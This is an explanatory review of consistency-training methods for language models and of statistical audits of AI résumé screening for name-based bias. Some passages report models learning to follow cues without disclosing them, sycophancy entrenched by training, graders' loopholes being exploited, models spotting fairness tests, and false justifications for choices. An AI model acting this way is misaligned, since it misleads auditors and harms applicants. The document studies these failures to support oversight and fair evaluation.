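A model that always answers yes gets a perfect consistency score. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem with MedGemma-4B, a model with about four billion parameters that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model gave a confident yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards no for "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. When they trained it only to give paraphrases the same answer, it learned to say yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

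They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for wrong answers. If p and p′ are the model's probabilities for the two wordings and y* is the correct answer, training minimises

½[KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] − λ[ln p(y*) + ln p′(y*)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A model that gives "yes" a 99% probability under both wordings therefore has no consistency penalty. But if the correct answer is "no", the second part adds 2 × 4.6 = 9.2 when λ is 1, the value Sadanandan and Behzadan used.

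After training on 500 pairs of paraphrases, the model changed its answer on 7 of 158 test questions (4.4%), compared with 23 (14.6%) before. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On X-rays from a different collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, so some of the gain carried over. Training directly on paraphrases made individual answers more stable, while rewriting complaints in one style had no detectable effect of this kind. But the questions had known answers, and the model was reading images, not judging people.

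The need for correct answers is an obstacle in hiring. An employer could use its own past decisions as the answers, but those may contain the bias it wants to remove. Invented résumés with planted strengths and weaknesses, like the ones Chen and Xiao used, might be a safer source of answers.

### Four ways to copy the clean answer

Another approach, *consistency training*, doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. It rewards a model for behaving alike on inputs that differ only in an irrelevant feature. In the most common form, that feature is a *cue*, which is text that points towards an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". The researcher prepares each question with and without the cue and trains the model to behave with the cue as it does without it. The four main methods differ in what has to match.

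Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches the text of the answer. The original model answers the clean prompt x₀, and that answer, y, becomes the target for the prompt with the cue, x. Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | x),

which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the model's own clean answers as the examples.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, works inside the model. If h(x) is the activation at some layer and token when the model reads the cued prompt, and h₀(x₀) is the original model's activation at the same place in the clean prompt, training minimises the average of

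‖h(x) − h₀(x₀)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that follow the cue. Like the midpoint edit of Karvonen and Marks, ACT removes an unwanted difference between activations, but the trained model then does this by itself.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) introduces attention consistency training (AttCT). When a language model processes a token, parts of the model called attention heads control how much it draws on each earlier token. AttCT trains the heads to spread their attention over the question the same way with or without the cue.

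The fourth method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the cued answer. In an example from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, a model picks the cued option in 40% of its answers when the cue is there and in 5% when it isn't. RMCT samples many answers to each prompt, 128 in their experiments, and gives each answer to the cued prompt the reward

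r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p).

Here p is the rate with the cue (0.40), p_ref is the rate without it (0.05), and T is 1 if this answer picks the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. The two kinds of answer earn

cued option: −(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21

any other option: −(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14.

Reinforcement learning then makes the first kind rarer and the second more common. The rewards shrink as the rates approach each other and reach zero when the rates match. If the model overcorrects and p falls below p_ref, the rewards change sign.

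A model can accept an applicant at the same rate under two names and still give different verdicts on individual runs. If it accepts the applicant half the time under either name, RMCT has nothing to correct, but running the model once under each name will produce different verdicts half the time. An employer would still have to deal with that variation separately.

RMCT has an advantage for names, though. The other three methods need a clean prompt to copy, but an application normally has some name on it. If the employer chose the version with a White man's name as the reference, training would teach the model to treat everyone the way it treated that version. RMCT can use the average rate over all the versions as its target. Imran and colleagues describe this option but tested the method only with a clean prompt.

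### Following a cue without mentioning it

BCT trains the model on answers to clean prompts, which never mention a cue because the prompts contain none. This trains the model both to stop following cues and to stop mentioning them, and it may learn the second better than the first. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation.

The researchers used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist one cue, a misleading argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on very hard exam questions with that cue and five others. When a cue still moved the answer towards the wrong option, both models mentioned it much less often than before BCT. This was true for the trained cue and, on average, for the other five. When the researchers repeated the training using only prompts without the cue, the models still mentioned cues about as often as before, so the consistency training itself caused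 the drop.

Some of these answer changes must be run-to-run variation, so there is no influence for the model to mention. If BCT removes many of the changes that a cue caused, random changes make up a larger share of the rest, and the rate of mentions falls even if the model discloses real influences as often as before. But this explanation doesn't fit the results for the other five cues well, because GPT-OSS-20B mentioned them less often after BCT even though its average tendency to follow them did not fall.

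RMCT rewards only the option a model chooses and does not constrain its reasoning. After this training, neither Llama nor GPT-OSS-20B mentioned any of the five new cues significantly less often, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. RMCT reduced how often the models followed the new cues, by as much as BCT did in Llama and by more in GPT-OSS-20B.

These were all quiz questions, but the danger is greater in hiring, where the models Karvonen and Marks tested already gave reasons that left out race and gender. Using BCT on job applications could make models' explanations even less useful to an auditor looking for the remaining bias.

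### Cues that are right, and cues that move

Each of the four methods came with its own data and tests, so their results couldn't be compared directly. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used each method to train two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question. The table shows how often a wrong cue led a model to miss a question it answered correctly without the cue.

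| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four methods worked on the trained cue, and RMCT worked best. But its result for Gemma is partly due to a mild form of the collapse to one answer. The trained model chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that leans towards D will seldom follow a cue that names A. Gemma collapsed almost completely at five of the seven training speeds that Gupta and colleagues tried for RMCT. BCT and ACT train the model to copy the original model's answers or activations, which vary from question to question, whereas RMCT compares two rates that can both drift.

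A suggested answer is sometimes right, so the researchers also took questions that the model got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before consistency training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less often, so they had learned to give less weight to suggestions without learning to tell right ones from wrong ones. The drop for right suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the model and training method.

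This follows from the objectives, since a model that ignores the cue satisfies all of them. The cue named a wrong option in 80% of the training questions. Even when the cue was right, BCT's target was the answer the model had given without it, which often contradicted the cue. For Gemma, the target contradicted the cue in 144 of the 239 questions with a correct cue.

Training a model to always ignore an applicant's name is less of a problem than training it to always ignore text that is only sometimes irrelevant, because a name is never the right reason to hire someone. A recruiter's note such as "I think she is strong" may be based on prejudice or on an hour-long interview, and a model trained to disregard such notes would lose the useful information along with the prejudice.

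The second weakness concerns position. On the test questions, all four methods removed at least 80% of wrong-cue following when the trained cue came first, as it had in training. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. In a further test with the cue at the very end of the prompt, BCT made Llama follow wrong cues slightly more than it had originally. RMCT on Llama depended least on position, though it too worked less well after the options. (On Gemma, RMCT also looked fairly steady, but most of that came from the preference for D.)

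One likely reason is that a language model reads from left to right. When the cue comes first, it can affect how the model processes every later word of the question, and ACT and AttCT train the model to keep that processing unchanged. When the cue comes last, the model has already read the question, so the cue can affect the answer by a shorter route. Gupta and colleagues looked for that route by finding the few attention heads that carry a cue to the answer. In the trained models, resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, much as it did in the original models. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%, so the route still worked after training for the cues that continued to affect answers.

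When the researchers placed BCT's training cues at four different points in the prompt, the trained models also resisted cues at the end, although on Llama this halved the effect for cues at the start. They then used the answer key to correct the training target whenever the cue was right. The model kept more of its tendency to follow correct cues, but it also resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues cite a more promising experiment by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whatever the cue. Those models still benefited from correct cues. Like the medical study, that experiment needed questions with known answers.

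All these results come from small models that had to answer quiz questions with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues ran each method with its authors' settings, so the ranking of the methods could change with other settings. The loss of correct cues is more likely to be general, since it appeared with all four methods and both models.

### Copying a fault

Using the model's own clean answer as the target assumes that the clean answer is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. They trained models to have a particular fault, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. One fault was sycophancy, or agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. To test for it, they had a user propose a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem and checked whether the model confirmed it.

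ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by an average of 10.0 points, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. But in models trained to exploit loopholes in how their work was graded, ACT reduced that behaviour by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani think the difference comes from how stable each fault is. The models exploited loopholes in many different ways, so there was no single habit to copy from one prompt to the next. The sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of agreement and praise, which training reinforced. This account is plausible, but they compared only four kinds of fault, all of which they had created on purpose.

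The result may be less alarming for models in ordinary use. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without the usual post-training, but the average change was close to zero in the post-trained versions. The BCT and ACT tests used models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and involved no decisions about people, but the mechanism could easily apply to hiring. If a model marks down résumés that list a historically Black college, it will do so even when the résumé has no name, and BCT would train it to give the same verdict with any name added. The trained model would then pass a name-swap audit while still penalizing the college.

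### Ratings of teachers

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, applied the idea of a clean prompt to judgments of people. Their models read transcripts of real American lessons and rated the teaching, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. Some prompts added a sentence about the teacher's experience, qualifications, race or gender, which should not change the rating of a given transcript. (A credential may be a clue to how good a teacher is in general, but the models had to rate what happened in the lesson.)

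The extra, irrelevant sentence changed the ratings of all seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated instructional support 1.48 points higher on average when the prompt described a teacher with more impressive formal education. GPT-5's rating differed by 2.82 points depending on whether the prompt included a high or a low rating from the user. Every model rated classroom management slightly lower, by up to 0.47 points, for a teacher described as a White woman than for one described as a Black man. The larger models agreed more closely with expert raters than the small ones did, but they were often more sensitive to the sentence.

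Telling the models to consider only relevant information was largely ineffective, so Nam and Demszky trained four small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model explain and rate a lesson twice, once with the extra sentence and once without. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, to make the model prefer the clean explanation y₊ over the influenced one y₋. DPO minimises

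−log σ(β[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))]),

where p is the probability that the model gives an answer when it reads the prompt with the extra sentence, p₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1.

The formula depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the clean answer and cuts that of the influenced answer to a tenth of its previous value, the objective improves even though both answers have become less likely. The lost probability can move to any other answer. Models trained with DPO often gave every lesson the same rating, the same collapse as in the X-ray study. Nam and Demszky prevented it in a similar way, by also training the models on the experts' ratings.

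The combined method reduced the effect of the extra sentence by 84% on average and raised the models' agreement with the experts by 52%. Much of the increase in agreement probably came from the expert ratings, and it looks large partly because the small Llama models had hardly agreed with the experts before. The training sentences were only about the teachers' experience, while the tests also included the other kinds of sentence.

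This is the most encouraging of the clean-prompt experiments for judging people, because it used real transcripts and expert ratings and greatly reduced bias. But it measured bias as an average shift, so the 84% reduction doesn't show how much more consistent the ratings of individual teachers became.

### A reward model with its own bias

A prompt that says the user is Black is naturally compared with the same prompt from a White user, and neither is a neutral baseline. Demir and colleagues at Meta trained a model on such matched pairs, varying race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). They began with the source of the training signal. In reinforcement learning for chatbots, this is usually a reward model, a second language model that has learned from human comparisons to score the quality of answers.

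Demir and colleagues collected answers that contained no words about race or gender and had Skywork, a widely available reward model, score each one under both versions of its prompt. The answers were identical, so the scores should have been the same, but Skywork gave higher scores under the White version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%. The average advantage was about 0.24 points on Skywork's scale for each.

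This preference for White and male prompts has no effect on training with GRPO, the method they used. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, 16 in this experiment, and compares each with the others, so adding 0.24 points to all 16 scores changes none of the comparisons. The reward model's general preference therefore can't explain why so many chat models lean slightly towards women and Black applicants, but it doesn't contradict that finding either.

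A smaller effect does remain in GRPO's comparisons within a group. Answers the model had written for White users scored 0.331 points higher under the White prompt than under the Black one, while answers written for Black users scored only 0.153 points higher. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus that an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15 points. Because the bonus depends on the content of the answer, GRPO rewards the model for writing differently for different people.

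Demir and colleagues started with a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations with no mention of people. It treated groups almost alike but was not very helpful. Training it with ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but widened the differences between groups. The resulting model had the largest gap of any version on the yes-or-no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues' study, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. It also did worst on questions where equal treatment was the right answer.

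Demir and colleagues' study, like Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison of models before and after post-training, is more direct evidence than release dates that post-training can create group differences. But Demir and colleagues used one small model and one reward model, and most of the training prompts asked for advice and information.

### Four objectives for a matched pair

Demir and colleagues then tried four training methods that compare the two versions of a prompt, x and x′. They applied these methods only to pairs where the difference should not matter, such as a request for cooking instructions.

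*Response Matching* penalises the model when the probabilities it gives to each next word differ between the two prompts. This comes closest to the definition of invariance, but it also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer y under both prompts and averages the scores:

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Here r is the reward, and τ is a simple program that swaps words such as "she" and "he" or "Black" and "White" so that the answer fits the other prompt. An answer that scores well under only one prompt loses some credit, but one that scores 10 and 2 still averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 under both.

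*Reward Expectation Matching* compares the answers written for the two groups. If μ is the average reward of the answers to x and μ′ that of the answers to x′, training also tries to reduce

½(μ − μ′)².

But the two averages come from different prompts, and reward model scores have no common scale across prompts. The models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change how well the scores fit the human judgments.

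Suppose a language model's answers for men and women are equally good, but the reward model gives them 5 points under the woman's prompt and 8 under the man's because it scores everything 3 points higher there. Reward Expectation Matching trains the language model to close this gap. That requires making the men's answers worse or the women's better, which creates a real difference in quality.

*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for men, swaps the gendered words, and scores them under the woman's prompt next to the answers written for women. It then does the same under the man's prompt. Training reduces

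½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where y and y′ are answers to x and x′, and E is the average. In the example, the first comparison is 5 against 5 and the second is 8 against 8, so there is no gap to close. If the answers for women were really worse, they would score lower under both prompts and the objective would register it. The objective also works against the bonus for tailored answers, because that bonus shows up as a difference between two sets of answers under one prompt.

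### Slower growth of the gaps

Models trained with each of the four objectives were about as helpful in general as those trained with ordinary GRPO. Three other language models judged the written answers on whether the advice, the tone and the assumptions about the person's ability would have been the same for the other group. They also checked for unnecessary comments about race or gender. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored best and ordinary GRPO worst. The judges agreed only moderately on individual answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

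The formulas of the other objectives help explain how they failed. A model trained with Reward Symmetrization added paragraphs about the user's identity, perhaps because these scored well under both prompts. With Response Matching, the answers for the two groups started out similar but became less so as they went on. For example, when asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model described the job and said that gender didn't matter, but for a female executive, it described the job as one about gender inclusion.

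Response Matching did well, however, on questions with a fixed choice of answers, which may be more relevant to screening. An employer that asks for a single "yes" or "no" wants the model to give that word the same probability under both prompts, and the answer is too short to drift. Demir and colleagues take the result as a warning that a model can pass fixed-choice tests and still treat people differently in conversation, but conversation matters less to an employer that uses only the one-word verdict.

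The four objectives slowed the growth of the gaps during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it or restored the invariance of the starting model. Giving more weight to the consistency term in Transformed Reward Expectation Matching narrowed the gap in the yes-or-no decisions further, but at the highest weight the model became less helpful and its written answers scored lower on invariance.

The results for decisions were weaker still when the training data also included prompts where race or gender matters and prompts that mention nobody, a mixture closer to what a developer would use. Demir and colleagues tested two of their objectives on this mixture. With both, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was the same as with ordinary GRPO, although the written answers were still more even-handed. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching also did worse than ordinary GRPO on questions where different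 treatment was correct. The gap in decisions may have remained because training compared only the quality of long answers, so a developer who wants consistent decisions may have to train on decisions.

The yes-or-no test measures the gap between groups, not how often answers flip. The starting model may also be even-handed partly because it has learned little about answering well, and so has had little chance to learn to answer differently for different groups. The program that swaps words does not change names, so Demir and colleagues' training covers people whose race or gender the prompt states outright, whereas a job application usually gives only a name.

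## How to check a claim of consistent judgment

An employer that buys a screening model may have only the vendor's word that the model judges applicants consistently. The employer can check this without seeing inside the model by submitting many versions of the same applications and comparing the verdicts. Most of the effort goes into choosing the right versions and collecting enough of them.

### Setting up the comparisons

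The auditor first lists which changes should affect the model's verdict and which should not. A missing licence should count against an applicant for a nursing job, but a different name or page layout should not. Polished or hedged prose could go on either list, depending on the job, so the auditor has to decide before seeing any results. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a finding can claim afterwards that the model was responding to something relevant.

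All versions of an application then have to state the same facts. A language model can write paraphrases cheaply, but it sometimes changes a detail. A short program can find changed figures by comparing each version with the original. In Priest's rewritten complaints, years differed from the original in 1.0% of versions and dollar amounts in 0.3%. Finding other changes requires reading the versions. Priest decided beforehand to trust a language model with this only if it caught at least 80% of deliberate changes. The two models he used seldom flagged the same rewrites, so a person should probably read a sample too.

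Each irrelevant change needs its own comparison, because a changed verdict can have several causes.

| Pair of requests | What a changed verdict can reflect |
|---|---|
| The same text, sent twice | Run-to-run variation |
| Two paraphrases under one name | Wording or run-to-run variation |
| One list in two orders | Order or run-to-run variation |
| Two names from the same group | Any change of name, or run-to-run variation |
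| Two names from different groups | The group, any change of name, or run-to-run variation |

Suppose 3% of verdicts change when the auditor resends the same text, 5% when the new name comes from the same group and 5.5% when it comes from a different group. An auditor who ran only the last comparison might blame race for all 5.5%, but the other two suggest that it accounts for about half a point. (This is only approximate, since two random changes can cancel.)

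A model whose verdicts don't depend on the applications would pass all of these comparisons. The auditor therefore adds positive controls, such as removing a required qualification. The auditor can also test the analysis by planting a disparity in the collected verdicts, such as by turning one in 50 of a group's acceptances into rejections. If the analysis misses it, a result of "no disparity" is weak evidence that none exists.

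### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Real job applications seldom come with proof of which candidate is better. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Jane Castleman and her colleagues therefore built pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better qualified by design. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred. They then wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one, two or three of these at random produced a weaker candidate, and adding preferred qualifications produced a stronger one. The stronger candidate in each pair has every qualification the weaker one has and at least one more, so comparing them doesn't require weighing one skill against another.

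To make equal pairs, the researchers reworded the base résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender, such as names or awards from professional associations. A model should decline to choose between the résumés in an equal pair. The researchers checked 54 unequal and 26 equal pairs by hand, removed four with small errors, and filtered out unequal pairs with only trivial differences. These corrections changed no model's score by more than 0.03.

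The table shows results for software engineering jobs from six of the nine models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Unequal pairs: chose the stronger | Unequal pairs: declined to choose | Equal pairs: declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |
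| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |

A check needs both equal pairs and pairs in which one candidate is stronger. Gemma 3 12B almost always found the stronger candidate, but it also picked a winner in 63% of the equal pairs. Llama 3.3 70B looked excellent on equal pairs, partly because it often declined to choose, even when one candidate was better.

The models were less accurate when the differences were small. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% of the pairs Claude had written and 93% of Gemini's. With three differences, it chose correctly 99% of the time. With one difference, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in only 50% and 59% of the same two sets, mostly because it did not choose a candidate.

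When the models had to pick one of two equal candidates, they generally chose White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models justified their choice with an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formats. A single choice of this kind doesn't show that race or gender decided it, because the two résumés also differed in wording. Showing an effect of race or gender requires averaging the choices over many pairs.

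### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. A vendor with the same 20 results could publish only the reassuring ones. The remedy in both cases is to write down, before collecting the data, the main comparison, the number of pairs, the cut-off for acceptance and the size of gap that would count as a failure.

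Priest stored a dated copy of his hypotheses before the data existed. He also recorded a digital fingerprint of the sample of complaints before generating any rewrites, so that nobody could swap complaints unnoticed. He ran the main analysis once, but he chose his limits for a "small" gap after seeing the results, and he labels those tests accordingly. An auditor who needs more data after a first look can collect it but should report it separately, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

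The report should give the group gap and the flip rate separately, both calculated from the decisions people would receive. In Priest's study, averaging made the scores steadier but hardly changed how often decisions flipped.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

An ordinary significance test assumes that the name makes no difference, then measures the evidence against that assumption. With only 20 pairs, there will seldom be enough evidence, so a vendor can pass by running a small test. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, the same test will flag a gap too small to matter.

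An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as some margin m. The model passes only if the data rule this out. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this approach for regulatory audits because it puts the burden of proof on the firm. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for a gap above +m and one for a gap below −m. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies between −m and +m. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error.)

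To calculate the interval, score each pair +1 if only version A wins acceptance, −1 if only version B does, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The average score is the group gap g. The squared score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the flip rate f. The variance of a score is therefore f − g², and the standard error of the gap over n pairs is

SE = √((f − g²) / n).

The 90% interval runs from g − 1.645 SE to g + 1.645 SE. The results below use this formula for three of the models that Gao and colleagues tested on 24,024 pairs of job applications.

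| Model | Race gap (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within ±0.5 points? | Within ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | −0.43 to +0.15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.68 to −0.02 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.40 | Yes | No | Yes |

(The significance column uses the ordinary 5% test. The intervals treat the pairs as independent, although groups of four shared a job advertisement, so they may be slightly too narrow.)

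GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both had "no significant difference", but only GPT-5.4-mini passes with a half-point margin. GPT-4o-mini has a clear gap, but it is smaller than one point. Statistics can't determine which margin is right. Somebody has to decide whether a half-point gap, which means five fewer interviews per thousand applicants, is acceptable.

A model can also pass while flipping individual decisions, as GPT-5.4-mini did in 7.4% of pairs. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out completely, leaving the average unchanged. Developers often describe compressed models, which are smaller copies that cost less to run, as equivalent to the originals because their average scores are similar. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found 145 comparisons in public test records where the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these,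 the two had answered different questions correctly. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh examined used a margin set in advance. A vendor that switches to a compressed model could report an unchanged average while many applicants' verdicts change.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose an auditor tests n independent pairs and sees no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

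p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 pairs produce no flips, the flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 pairs with no flips. With one flip in 300 pairs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Estimating a gap usually takes more data. With a flip rate of 5% and a gap near zero, the number of pairs needed to estimate the gap to within half a point, at 95% confidence, is

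n = 1.96² × f / 0.005² = 3.84 × 0.05 / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700.

The number of pairs needed depends on the flip rate, because flips add noise that hides the gap. In Gao and colleagues' race test, the models' flip rates ranged from 2.3% to 15.2%, which would require about 3,500 and 23,400 pairs, respectively. Using the same applications under both names greatly reduces the number needed. With a 50% acceptance rate and a 5% flip rate, an auditor who gave each group different applications would need ten times as many.

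An estimate within half a point is still not enough to pass an equivalence test with a half-point margin. With 7,700 pairs, a model with no gap at all would pass only about a quarter of the time, because its interval is nearly as wide as the range it has to fit into. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the auditor needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × f / m².

Singh uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success. But both tests have to succeed, and the chance of that is only 60%.

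| Aim, with a flip rate of 5% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap to within 0.5 points | 7,700 |
| Pass with a margin of 1 point, true gap zero | 4,300 |
| Pass with a margin of 0.5 points, true gap zero | 17,100 |
| Pass with a margin of 0.5 points, true gap 0.3 points | 77,000 |

(The last three rows give an 80% chance of passing.)

The pairs also have to be independent. An auditor could make 300 pairs by putting 25 pairs of names on 12 résumés, but if a model's decision on a résumé isn't close, it will probably be the same under every name. In the worst case, the 300 pairs provide no more evidence than 12 would. With no flips in 12 pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 22%.

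### Certificates

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, turn this kind of calculation into a formal certificate. They define a source of prompt sets, Δ, in which the prompts in each set differ only in the demographic group they mention. They draw sets at random, collect the model's answers and run an automatic bias detector D, which returns 0 if it finds no bias. The certificate gives a lower and an upper limit on

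Pr[D(f(P₁), …, f(Pₛ)) = 0],

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts in a random set from Δ and f is the model. The limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any number of successes and failures. With no biased answers in 300 sets, its two-sided 95% interval would put the rate of bias between 0 and 1.2%. (The 1% above is the one-sided version.)

The limits hold only if the auditor draws the sets independently from the same source. Chaudhary and colleagues placed random text before a fixed group of prompts. Some of this text was meaningless, and some came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Text based on jailbreaks was especially effective at producing biased answers. A model's certificate can therefore differ considerably when only the text before the question changes.

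An employer could draw 300 applications at random from last year's files and test each under two names. If no verdict changes, the 1% limit applies to applications like last year's. Suppose those files contain only engineers, whose verdicts change 0.5% of the time, but half of this year's applicants are nurses, whose verdicts change 10% of the time. The overall rate is now 5.25%, even though the 1% limit was correct for last year's applications. The limit is also an average, so a group that makes up less than 1% of applicants could get a different verdict under every new name without pushing the overall rate above 1%.

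### A guarantee for each token

A certificate describes a model as it is. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, instead change how the model writes and attach a guarantee to each token. At every step they run the model on the original prompt and on a masked copy, in which placeholders replace names and other sensitive words. They then blend the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

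ẑ = (1 − λ)z + λz_masked.

λ sets how much weight the masked copy gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Fayyazi and colleagues chose about 0.6. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for an applicant 70% of the time under one name, 50% under another and 40% with the name masked. Blending with a λ of 0.6 changes the first two figures to 52% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8.

COFT next makes a list of permitted tokens, which must have a high enough probability both after blending and in the masked copy. Fayyazi and colleagues set the threshold on a separate collection of texts so that, at each step,

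Pr(the correct next token is on the list) ≥ 1 − α,

with α at 0.10 in their chosen setting. This guarantees that the correct token remains available at least 90% of the time on average. It doesn't guarantee that the model will pick it, or that two names will get the same verdict. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would leave both "yes" and "no" on the list under either name, and the model would still accept the first name more often.

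The guarantee also requires the new prompts to be exchangeable with the texts that set the threshold, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. Résumés from a new profession or in a new format could break this condition. If no token meets the threshold, COFT picks the most probable token after blending, and the guarantee does not cover that choice.

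A guarantee for each step also does not cover a whole explanation. The safe way to combine the steps is to add up their chances of failure, and ten steps at 10% each add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. Covering 100 tokens with 95% confidence would require a chance of failure (α) of 0.05% at every step.

COFT reduced measured bias by 30% to 55% on standard tests with little loss of ability. On a hiring dataset, it cut the gap in one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, from 0.184 to 0.118. But it masks only the words the user or a detector identifies, so a college or neighbourhood can still reveal an applicant's group.

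### When a pass does not carry over to real use

Karvonen and Marks found that adding company details to a bare prompt could bring back a racial gap. Invented résumés can also make a model look better than it is. When Castleman and her colleagues repeated their test on real résumés posted to Reddit, the average share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points. An auditor should therefore use the employer's full prompt and, where possible, real applications.

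Models can often detect that a set of nearly identical applications is a fairness test. The auditor can make detection less likely by submitting applications one at a time, if the employer's system does the same, or by having the model rank applications of different quality.

Testing only some combinations of names and applications can leave one group with weaker applications, as it did in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks. They avoided this in their main experiment by putting every name on every application. An auditor who can't test every combination should give each application the same number of names from each group.

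A model can also pass a test with fixed answer choices and still treat people differently in free text, as one model trained by Demir and colleagues did. If an employer uses written summaries or feedback, the auditor has to test those too, with readers who don't know which name the model was given for each text. The auditor also needs to check the software that extracts the verdict from a written answer. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the extraction rule raised a model's measured accuracy on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its answers were the same. Keeping the raw answers and reading a sample by hand would reveal such a problem.

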